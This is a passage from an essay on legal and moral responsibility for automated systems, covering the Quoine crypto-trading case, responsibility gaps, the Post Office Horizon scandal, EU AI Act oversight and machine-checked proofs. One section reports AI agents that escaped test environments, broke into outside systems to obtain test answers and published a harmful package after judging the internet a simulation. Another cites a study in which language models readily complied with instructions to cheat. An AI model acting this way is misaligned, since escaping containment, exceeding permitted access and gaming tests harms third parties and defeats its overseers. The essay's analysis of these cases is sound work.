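Quoine's main defence was that the two customers had made a mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side is mistaken about a basic term and the other side knows it. Under a more flexible rule, a court can set a contract aside if the other side ought to have known about the mistake and acted unconscionably. But a mistaken assumption about the circumstances does not make a contract void. In an English case of 1871, a racehorse trainer bought new oats, believing they were old. The court held that he could not escape the contract merely because the farmer had noticed his error. The farmer would also have had to know that the trainer thought he was being promised old oats.

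According to the majority, the two customers were in much the same position as the trainer. They had wrongly assumed that the exchange would keep working, but their contracts with B2C2 had no term to that effect. In case this reasoning was wrong, the judges also considered what B2C2 had known.

### Whose knowledge counts?

Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they took place, around midnight. The trial judge compared the trading software with a kitchen blender. If it matters what someone knew or intended when a blender was running, the obvious person to ask is whoever put in the ingredients and turned it on. He thought that for trading software this person had to be the programmer, who had caused it to work as it did.

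The majority agreed. B2C2's software was deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output. The judges could therefore trace a trade back to the person who had made the software respond that way. They refused to ask what the traders would have agreed to face to face, because the traders had chosen to deal through programs and had not bargained for a last look at the terms.

The majority asked whether Boonen had set the fallback price knowing that only someone making a mistake would ever accept it, and had meant to take advantage of that. They would also have taken into account anything he learned between writing the program and the trades. He did not have to foresee this particular mistake, as long as he had that type of mistake in mind. But the trial judge had found that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the software running and protect the company, and that he thought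 it unlikely anyone would accept it. The majority concluded that he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events".

Lord Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He agreed that this was not a mistake about a term, but he would have let Quoine cancel the trades under the more flexible rule. In an ordinary case, a judge asks how a deal looked to someone who knew the state of the market. Mance saw no reason to skip this question just because the traders had used computers, which he called "outworkers, not overlords". Boonen had emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Any reasonable trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

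Both tests are somewhat artificial. The majority looked for knowledge of a midnight trade in a programmer who had written the code months earlier, and Mance relied on an imagined observer. Mance's test seems to me closer to why people find such a bargain unfair, but it is harder to apply once machines have made further trades based on the results. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had resold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. Mance could set this aside because neither side had argued that it prevented a cancellation, but an innocent buyer might object in another case.

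### When nobody chose the price

The trial judge expected the law to develop further for a computer that could be said "to have a mind of its own". The majority's reasoning depends on the software being deterministic. Many agents built on language models are not deterministic, because the software around the model picks some of the words partly by chance.

The main difficulty is that no person chose a language model's response, not that chance may have affected it. Suppose Boonen's program had chosen at random between two prices he had typed in. It would not have been deterministic, but he would have known exactly what it might do. Engineers can make a language model deterministic, so that in principle the same input always leads to the same output, but nobody typed in the price it offers. Someone who works back from a trade will find a very large number of small adjustments that a training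 program made.

It may also be unclear who the programmer is. The engineers who trained the model may never have thought about cryptocurrency. The developers who turned it into a trading agent may only have told it to make a profit, and the trader who starts it may only have added a budget. If a court considers only what these people had in mind, a company could keep almost any windfall as long as its staff had thought very little about what the agent might do. Two critics of the trial judgment, Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, made a similar objection even to deterministic trading. They argued that someone who doesn't know a contract exists cannot know that the other side has made a mistake in it, so the rule on mistakes might never apply to people who trade by algorithm.

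Suppose a software agent's log contains the line "This price must be a mistake, so buy before they notice." A human trader who wrote that would lose the bargain. But the guide to the Model Law describes automated systems as tools without a will or mind of their own, and no person at the company has read the log. Under the majority's test, the company would probably keep its profit. It would lose the profit under Mance's test, which a judge could apply without deciding whether the software knew anything, because a reasonable trader would also have recognised the mistake.

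Article 8 of the Model Law goes some way in Mance's direction. It is optional, and the whole article stands in square brackets. It prevents one party from relying on what the other party's system did if two conditions hold:

- The other party could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The party that wants to rely on it knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the other party did not expect it.

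The article would not help the traveller, because strict conditions are fairly predictable with cheap tickets and the railway could not have known that she minded. She would have a much better case if the agent had bought her 400 seats on the same train. Article 8's effect on B2C2 is harder to judge. The test in UNCITRAL's guide is what a reasonable person "in the same situation" would have known. A trader watching the screen would have known that the price was absurd, but a trader who was asleep would not, so judges could disagree about Article 8 as they did in Singapore.

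Businesses can avoid some of this uncertainty by agreeing in advance on what counts as unexpected. The European Law Institute, which proposes model legislation, adopted rules in 2025 for digital assistants that make contracts for consumers. They cover the supply of the assistant as well as the effects of using it. The institute is now working with UNCITRAL on terms that businesses can put into their own contracts. A working draft by Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, which the institute has not yet approved, offers three definitions of an "unexpected outcome". It can be an action that:

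- falls outside the parameters or purposes stated in the contract
- the parties could not reasonably have expected, given the nature of the system and what they were using it for
- deviates from the parameters or objectives that the user set.

The choice of definition would have mattered in the Singapore case. Under the third definition, B2C2's software did nothing unexpected, because Boonen had chosen the price of 10 bitcoin. Under the second, a sale at 250 times the market rate looks very unexpected. Under the first, the answer would depend on whether the contract limited prices.

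The draft also offers four ways to deal with an unexpected outcome. Under the simplest, the outcome does not bind the system's user. Under another, the user can object and ask for a joint review. The other two require the user to give prompt notice, and one of them expressly allows the user to accept the outcome. A business could then reject only the surprises that hurt it. Unlike Article 8, none of the four depends on whether the other side could have known of a problem. This is generous to the business that started the system and may be hard on a seller who had no reason for suspicion.

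### Is accepting a risk a kind of understanding?

These rules hold people to a machine's results because they chose to use the machine and because others need to rely on it. None of the rules treats starting a machine as proof that someone understood what it would do, though a person who starts one may at least understand that she is taking a risk.

Dhanoa thinks the Singapore courts reached the right result but were wrong to consider only the programmer's knowledge. He suggests first asking whether the party had taken on the risk of a mistake, a question from American law. According to the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of that law, one way people bear this risk is by knowing that their knowledge is limited but treating it as sufficient. Lawyers call this conscious ignorance. It would describe a traveller who thinks, "I don't know which ticket I'll get, but I'll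 take whatever comes."

How much a person understands when she starts a machine depends on what she knows about the risk. Someone who buys a lottery ticket doesn't know which number will win, but she knows what she could win and that the most she can lose is the price she paid. She understands the bet, even if she knows nothing about the machine that draws the numbers. Someone else might tick a box to accept "all risks" of using a trading program without knowing whether she could lose ten euros or her house. She has also accepted the risk, perhaps in a way that binds her, but she hardly knows what it is.

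The two customers in the Quoine case were closer to the second person. They had signed up to an exchange where filled orders were irreversible, but a co-founder of one customer, Pulsar, testified that the firm had never contemplated trades so far from the market price. The law could still hold Pulsar to the bargain and make it carry the risk, but that did not show that Pulsar had understood the risk.

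"What if" questions about the limits of what a machine might do can test this kind of understanding. For example, could the booking agent buy two tickets or spend 500 euros? A traveller who can answer most such questions correctly has some predictive understanding, even if she can't say which train she will be on. If she can't answer them, others can tell from her assent who will pay, but it shows very little understanding. Anders would add that some risks are too large for anyone to grasp, even people who can state them correctly.

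A machine's makers can also make its limits easier to know. If a few lines of ordinary code stop the booking agent from spending more than 200 euros, even a beginner can know the most she could lose on a ticket. Quoine's exchange had no comparable limit. Its software did not check whether customers owned the bitcoin it was selling for them, so it sold about 3,000 on behalf of Pulsar, which had about 13.5. A simple check could have prevented most of that loss without anyone having to foresee Boonen's fallback price.

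## Who answers for what a machine did when nobody understood it?

The judges in Singapore only had to decide whether a sale would stand, so they did not need to blame anyone. When a machine injures a child or its records help send an innocent person to prison, people also want to know who was at fault, and that usually depends on what somebody understood.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person can be blamed only if she had control over what happened, so that she could have acted differently, and knew what she was doing or could have found out. Few people would blame a driver who has his first epileptic seizure at the wheel, because he has no control over the car. Few would blame a nurse who injects the wrong drug from a bottle the factory mislabelled, because she controls the syringe but does not know what is in it.

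Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that when a machine learns, there may be nobody who meets these conditions. He started with how people assign responsibility for ordinary machines. An operating manual describes what a machine will do, which passes control from the manufacturer to the operator. Even a candle has a kind of unwritten manual, because everybody knows how candles burn. A man who burns his house down with one is therefore to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

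No manual can describe everything a learning machine will do. Matthias imagined a lift that keeps adjusting itself to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer built the lift properly, but the lift has since changed its settings in response to passengers. The manufacturer could not have prevented all such mistakes, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

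Human supervision does not always help. Another of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Nobody there can check its diagnoses, and a clinic with an experienced pathologist would not need the program. Matthias concluded that it would be unjust to blame people for things they could not control, so society must either give up learning machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap".

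Accidents without a culprit are not new, though. Matthias himself describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars into a hole during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss. The lack of a culprit is a problem only if somebody should have been responsible.

Matthias also sets a very high standard for prediction. He thinks it is no use knowing, for example, that 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance, since this guarantees nothing about a particular lift. But people are often to blame for taking a risk without knowing how it will turn out. A drunk driver is to blame even though he cannot predict whether he will hit anyone.

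### A robot dog that learns to gallop

Another of Matthias's cases is a good test of the replies to him. A family owns a robot dog that keeps adjusting its walk. It learns that galloping saves battery power, and one day it gallops into a small child and injures him. Suppose the child is a neighbour's.

The most direct reply is that somebody chose to sell this dog. The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that responsibility gaps are not inevitable, because people decide whether to release a machine that nobody can control. The manufacturer knew that the dog would change its walk and that many customers would have children. Even without foreseeing galloping, it could have realised that the dog might knock someone over, and it could have limited the dog's speed. Matthias concedes part of this in a footnote, where he says a manufacturer might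 be responsible for selling learning lifts without a proper warning.

The reply is weaker if the manufacturer was careful. Suppose it did limit the dog's speed, test the dog for a year with child-sized dummies and warn the parents, and the dog then hurt the boy in a way that none of the tests had suggested. Selling the dog was reasonable, so it would be odd to blame the manufacturer for it. Some people would call the injury an accident, like the loss of the Mars vehicle. Others would feel that a company that profits from an unpredictable machine should still bear some responsibility for the harm it does.

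The parents could instead agree beforehand to take responsibility for whatever the dog does. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens have similarly proposed that a senior officer accept responsibility in advance for everything an autonomous weapon does, including acts the officer could not have foreseen. This would settle who has to resign and give the officer a strong reason to be careful about using the weapon. But someone who volunteers to go to prison in a burglar's place does not become guilty of the burglary. The parents may also have accepted responsibility just by ticking a box in the dog's app, in which case the agreement mainly protects the manufacturer.

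A third group of philosophers, including Daniel Tigard, distinguish answering for an event from deserving blame for it. Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame him, but people would think badly of him if he felt no worse than a bystander. He might visit the family, explain what happened and try to make amends. The dog's owners and its manufacturer could owe the injured boy's family the same things, even if neither could have foreseen that it would gallop.

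The law already treats some harm this way. In Germany, the keeper of a pet dog must pay for injuries it causes even if the keeper did nothing wrong. An EU product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale when they decide whether it was defective.

This distinction fits the case of the robot dog best, because it gives the boy's family most of what they could reasonably want without requiring that anyone knew what would happen. Fenoglio's claim that responsibility stays with people is also easiest to defend if it means that they must answer for what machines do. But answering for something includes explaining it, so even willing engineers cannot fully answer for what the dog did if they cannot find out why it galloped towards the boy.

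### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, two philosophers in Delft, asked how people could prevent such gaps by designing machines differently. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), they set two conditions for keeping a machine under human control:

- Tracking requires the machine's behaviour to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons.
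- Tracing requires that people can trace what the machine does back to at least one person involved in its design or use. This person must understand what the machine can do and what effects it may have, and must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

A landmine can meet the tracing condition without meeting the tracking condition. The soldier who lays it may know exactly what it can do and accept responsibility for it, but it will explode whether an enemy or a child steps on it.

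The case of the robot dog meets neither condition. Its owners have a good reason to want it to slow down near children, but it adjusts its walk only to save power. The engineers know that it invents new ways of walking but have never seen the flat. The owners know that the neighbour's son likes to play on the carpet but don't know that the dog can gallop. Together they know enough to prevent the accident, but no one person does.

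The tracing condition requires predictive understanding more than operational understanding. An owner who has seen the dog gallop in a demonstration, and knows that it may pick up other habits, can decide to switch it off when children visit. She can do this without knowing how it learned to gallop, but she needs to know that switching it off is her job, and an owner who thinks the dog is a toy may not realize that.

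Designers can aim to meet the conditions, but the conditions are less helpful after an accident in which nobody had the required understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could say that whoever put the dog on sale should have made sure somebody had that understanding. That is a good answer, but it relies on Johnson's point that the manufacturer had a choice.

### Cheating by setting a goal

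If people are to blame only for what they knew a machine would do, they have a reason not to find out. In 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested whether people behave less honestly when they can leave the details to a machine (*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, *Nature*, 2025).

In the basic task, participants saw the result of a die roll and had to report it. They earned more for higher numbers, so someone who rolled a two could make money by reporting a six. Some participants reported the numbers themselves, and others had a machine do it. They instructed the machine in one of three ways:

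- They wrote rules, by filling in which number the machine should report for each result.
- They chose the data for training the machine, which could consist of honest or dishonest reports.
- They set a goal, by turning a dial between maximising accuracy and maximising profit.

About 95 per cent of the people who reported for themselves were honest. The share fell to about 75 per cent among those who wrote rules and 12 to 16 per cent among those who set a goal. Choosing the training data also led to more cheating. The pattern was similar whether participants had to use the machine or could choose to.

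Someone who writes a rule has to state that a two should become a six, but someone who turns the dial towards profit can get the same lie without stating it and tell herself that she never asked for it. Some participants may have chosen a middle setting without thinking of it as cheating, so the figures may overstate how many were deliberately dishonest. The stakes were also small. But the gap between 75 per cent and 16 per cent is too large to dismiss, and many real instructions to software agents resemble the dial more than the rules.

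In other experiments, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a person or a language model. They did not consistently ask the model to cheat more, but it was much more likely to comply with requests to cheat. When told to cheat as much as possible on the die rolls, GPT-4 complied 93 per cent of the time and people 42 per cent. Köbis and colleagues found that explicitly banning this kind of cheating reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

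A clerk who refuses to falsify a report stops her employer from cheating, and a clerk who obeys is still a witness. An employer who uses software instead may face neither obstacle. If he tells it to maximise profit and deliberately avoids finding out how it does so, his ignorance is his own choice. Lawyers call this wilful blindness and often treat it as equivalent to knowledge.

### The person nearest the machine

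Blame can also fall on someone who had very little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when a complex automated system fails, people tend to blame the human operator closest to it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

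One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A valve stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it. A light on the control panel went out when the system sent the valve a command to close, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. They then made matters worse by cutting back the emergency cooling water. Many people blamed the accident on human error, but the panel's designers had not made it show what the operators most needed to know.

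In a more recent case, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but its software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators criticised both Vasquez and Uber's safety practices. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

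Vasquez was partly at fault, so a moral crumple zone need not be an innocent person. Elish's argument helps explain why only Vasquez ended up in criminal court. Elish relied on a few case studies, which cannot show how often operators take the blame for others. But the British Post Office scandal shows that this can happen hundreds of times with a single computer system.

### Seema Misra's missing £74,000

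Subpostmasters are self-employed people who run local post offices in Britain. From about 1999 they had to keep their accounts on Horizon, a computer system supplied by the company that became Fujitsu's British arm. At the end of each accounting period, the cash in the branch had to match Horizon's figure. If the cash fell short, the Post Office generally demanded the difference from the subpostmaster.

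Some of these shortfalls existed only in the software. In 2015, someone at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, tried to record receiving £8,000 in cash. The screen did not move on, so she kept pressing "Enter". Horizon recorded the £8,000 four times, and the branch appeared to be missing £24,000 that it had never received.

Seema Misra took over a post office in West Byfleet, near London, in 2005, and Horizon soon showed shortfalls. She paid in her own money and borrowed from relatives, then signed accounts she knew did not match the cash. In 2010 a jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000. She was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

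The case against Misra depended on Horizon's figures, and a Fujitsu engineer testified to support them. Her lawyers had asked for more data about possible faults. Shortly before the trial, Post Office and Fujitsu staff had discussed a bug that affected dozens of branches, but nobody told the defence. The Court of Appeal overturned her conviction in 2021.

Misra had no control over Horizon's errors and could not trace them because she could not see its code or full records. She was still the easiest person to blame, because her branch was short of money and her signature was on the accounts.

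People wrote Horizon's code line by line, and the system did not learn. Engineers could find its bugs and sometimes did. The public inquiry concluded in July 2025 that a number of Post Office employees knew, or at least should have known, that the early version of Horizon could make errors. Plenty of people therefore met the knowledge condition, so this was not a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense. The Post Office blamed people who did not understand the system, while those who knew more escaped blame for years.

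### "The computer is always right"

A change in the rules of evidence made such convictions easier. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required prosecutors to show that a computer was working properly before relying on its records. Critics objected that good cases might fail on a technicality. According to the Law Gazette, the Post Office wanted the requirement removed, and Parliament repealed the section in 1999. Courts then presumed that a computer had worked properly unless someone produced evidence that it had not. The British government's call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), describes this presumption as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise.

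The presumption makes some sense, because courts would get little done if prosecutors had to prove in every case that a phone can keep time. But it left subpostmasters to find faults in a system they could not inspect. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years, and that most of those 90 convictions also came after the Post Office first used Horizon in 1996. The increase alone should have made people question whether the thefts that appeared in Horizon's records were real. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in 2024.

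Reform of the presumption has been slow. The government asked for views in January 2025. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour member of the House of Lords, proposed bringing back section 69, and in March she proposed a new scheme for testing and challenging computer evidence. Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) shows that peers expected ministers to change the rules of court procedure but leave the presumption in place. Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the subpostmasters, called it an "absurdity" to keep treating computer evidence as reliable. Lord Beamish added that the Post Office was opposing an appeal over Capture, an even older accounting program that ran from floppy disks.

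In the same debate, Baroness Kidron asked how someone harmed by a computer error could prove it without proper access to the system. With a trained model, even full access might not be enough. The test in section 69 was whether a computer was operating properly, which makes sense for a program that adds up cash. But an expert could confirm that a trained model had done every multiplication correctly and still not know whether its answer was right. A useful rule for such models would have to take into account how often they are wrong in similar cases, and give the defence the means to test them.

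### Agents that left their test environments

In the summer of 2026, AI companies had to explain attacks they had not ordered. While OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, its agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face concluded the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports California's allegation that about 700 agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days.

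Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company had told the models they had no internet access. They did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environments, and neither company noticed for months. In one test, a model published a harmful software package, which 15 real computers downloaded and ran. The model had written in its reasoning that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then concluded that the internet it could see was a simulation.

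Nobody at Anthropic chose the targets or knew that the connection was open, but the company could have found out that the models were online. It listed things that it and Irregular could have done, such as checking every connection before the tests and watching the logs during them. The incidents therefore do not leave a responsibility gap, unlike Matthias's example, in which the manufacturer could not have found out what the lift would do. Anthropic answered for the incidents by writing that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but it did not settle how much of the blame belonged to Irregular.

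Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which took effect in January 2026, a company sued over harm caused by AI cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, so what its staff knew still matters.

Two lawsuits against OpenAI depend partly on this. The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued in September, alleging that OpenAI's staff caused the break-in "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", partly by switching off safeguards against hacking and giving the agents tasks they could not solve as intended (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). California's attorney general sued in November and called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

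According to the state's complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If many of these incidents happened before July, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that the attack on Hugging Face was a surprise. The company calls the non-profit's case "completely without merit" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). It told the Associated Press that the state appeared to be singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

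The European Commission has not yet accused OpenAI or Anthropic of breaking the law. Its AI Office asked both companies for information in October, after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were not enough, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin that month or in January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

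The EU's AI Act may not apply, because it exempts research and both companies were testing their models when the attacks happened. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but some legal experts doubt that the Act covers such research. If they are right, the Act will not cover companies while they are testing their models, which is when they know least about what the models can do.

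## Can someone oversee a machine they do not understand?

The AI Act may not cover experiments inside a company, but it does cover systems that companies sell or put to use. If a system counts as high-risk, Article 14 requires its maker to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, quote the list of things that overseers must be able to do, as far as the circumstances call for them:

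- properly understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- bring it to a safe halt, with a stop button or something similar.

Nothing on this list clearly requires operational understanding. A commuter who has used the booking agent for a year knows a good deal about its capacities and limitations without knowing anything about its parameters. But the Act doesn't specify how much an overseer has to know, and Sterz and colleagues complain that this leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

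Courts will not have to settle the matter soon. Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that summer to delay it. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028.

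### A phone contract for ten euros a month

People subject to an automated decision already have some rights to an explanation. The EU Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns a woman, CK, who was refused a mobile phone contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked for the reasons, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and said that it had weighted certain facts about her equally. Yet this information suggested that her credit was very good.

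EU data protection law entitles people in CK's position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought this should include the mathematical formula and the value the company had given her for each factor. The Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Even if the calculation is complicated, the company has to explain the procedure it actually applied, so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much CK may see.

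A formula would have put CK in the position of the clerk who can carry out Euclid's method without knowing what 18 is. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. If the company tells her that she would have got the contract had she lived at a different address, she has something to object to, even if she has never seen the formula. She can't test the statement herself because she can't rerun the program with another address, but a regulator with access to the program could.

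CK needs an explanation of one decision after it has gone against her, while an overseer has to notice which of many decisions are wrong, preferably before they do harm.

### Four conditions for an overseer

Sterz and colleagues start from the idea that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that a person can do this effectively if, and only if, she meets four conditions:

- She has causal power, meaning that she can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives her none.
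- She has epistemic access. She knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know what would reduce it.
- She has self-control, so she can decide what to do and then do it. Someone who watches a fleet of self-driving cars for hours while nothing happens may be unable to keep her mind on the job.
- She has fitting intentions. A racist who oversees a university's admissions software could use his power to override it against the applicants he dislikes.

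The operators at Three Mile Island had the power to keep cooling water flowing, but a light on their panel misled them about whether a valve was closed. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in the Uber self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, could have braked, but she was looking at her phone.

The first three conditions are also the usual conditions for moral responsibility, so Sterz and colleagues sum up their view as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". If they are right, a company can't improve its oversight by seating someone in front of a screen to take the blame, because a person who knows too little to be responsible for an accident also knows too little to prevent it. The tracing condition for human control rests on a similar idea. Article 14 covers power and knowledge fairly well but barely addresses intentions, which may depend on the job itself.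 *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) recommends making the work motivating and satisfying, since this could make people more likely to want to do it properly.

On this account, someone can oversee a machine without knowing how it works, as long as she knows enough to reduce the risk. But it can be hard to know enough about a machine that is better at the task than its overseer. Sterz and colleagues mention the irony that companies often bring in AI to improve on human experts and then ask the same experts to supervise it. If a diagnostic program is right more often than the doctor who oversees it, most of their disagreements may be her mistakes, and she can't use her own judgement to tell which ones aren't.

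### Proofs that hardly anyone follows

One way around this problem is to check the machine's results by a method that doesn't depend on the overseer's judgement. Mathematicians have taken this furthest, with Lean, a programming language for writing proofs in such detail that software can check every step. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, describes a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic generated. The blogger's computer ran out of memory, but a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores confirmed that the code compiled, so nobody had to read every line.

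Someone still has to read the statement that the lines prove. Fermat's theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> if *n* is 3 or more. The blog post gives a two-line version in Lean that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>. People would discover that mistake, because Lean would reject any proof of a false statement. A statement that is true but too easy is more dangerous. If someone had accidentally covered only the case in which *a* and *b* are equal, Lean would accept a short, correct proof of something that isn't Fermat's theorem. Lean can check that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one its writer needed.

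In practice, the statement Lean checks can differ from the theorem a paper claims. Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper, so Lean has not confirmed the proof of the conjecture. Four days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

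An expert can usually do this quickly for an ordinary theorem. But the blog post also describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most exotic ones. With Lean, people don't have to follow the proof, but they still have to understand the statement, which is a big job here.

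Many mathematicians object that the point of mathematics is understanding, not correct proofs. On 11 September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. According to Howlett's *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, this was three days after OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but they write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and that mass-producing answers could damage how mathematicians simplify and teach new ideas.

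In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, the mathematician Henry Cohn (2026) argues that even people who only want answers can't leave the understanding to others, because someone who lacks understanding is unlikely to ask the question whose answer would help them most. He also finds that AI systems often produce cryptic, needlessly complicated proofs that are slow and unpleasant for experts to work through.

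Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that standards of understanding have always changed. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb, and it may likewise "take a village" to understand what AI systems produce. The comparison is fair only up to a point, because the people who wrote those pages understood their own parts and could answer questions about them. A machine-written proof may have no such person until somebody works to understand it, and Cohn points out that mathematicians get less credit for that work than for a discovery.

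### Trusting a process without seeing inside it

Most tasks are harder to check than a proof. Nobody can formally define "a good journey to Lyon" in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and a doctor has to decide whether to believe a risk score before knowing if the patient will die. Juan Durán, a philosopher in Delft, thinks people can be justified in trusting such results even if nobody can see how the machine produced them.

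Durán and Nico Formanek set out this view, called computational reliabilism, in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). It holds that people may trust a result if the process that produced it gives accurate results most of the time. They can establish that a process is reliable by testing the program against known answers, checking that small changes in its assumptions don't greatly change the results, looking at how well similar programs have done, and asking experts. Doctors have long judged medicines in much the same way, and prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone discovered how it works.

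Durán and Karin Jongsma applied the view to medicine in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). They argued that demands for transparency often only move the problem, because a second program that explains the first one also needs somebody to vouch for it. They also argued that a doctor who has good reason to believe a reliable program's result must still consider what would be best for the patient before acting on it.

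The pneumonia algorithm that rated patients with asthma as low-risk is a difficult case for this view. Suppose a similar algorithm is correct for 97 per cent of patients and wrong for the other 3 per cent, all of whom have asthma. It is very reliable for pneumonia patients in general but useless for those with asthma. An asthmatic patient belongs to both groups, so the overall success rate doesn't tell her doctor whether to trust her score. Someone has to think of checking the results for asthmatic patients separately, which requires some understanding of medicine but not of the algorithm's parameters.

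A good record may also stop being relevant. The classifier that relied on snow would have had an excellent record until someone showed it a wolf on grass. A company may replace the model behind its agent every few months, and it is unclear how much of the old model's record applies to the new one. Someone must also be able to tell which past answers were right, and this becomes harder as machines take on tasks that are too hard for experts.

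Durán could reply that these are all reasons for better testing, not for looking inside the machine. That seems mostly right. Zhu and colleagues report the philosopher Emily Sullivan's argument that people can learn about the world from a model without knowing every detail of its computation, as long as they have evidence that its results describe what they are studying. But whoever decides what to test needs a good idea of where the machine might fail. Reliability also gives CK no grounds to challenge her score. If the company tells her that its scores are right 95 per cent of the time, she still doesn't know whether hers is among the other 5 per cent.

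### Do explanations help people catch errors?

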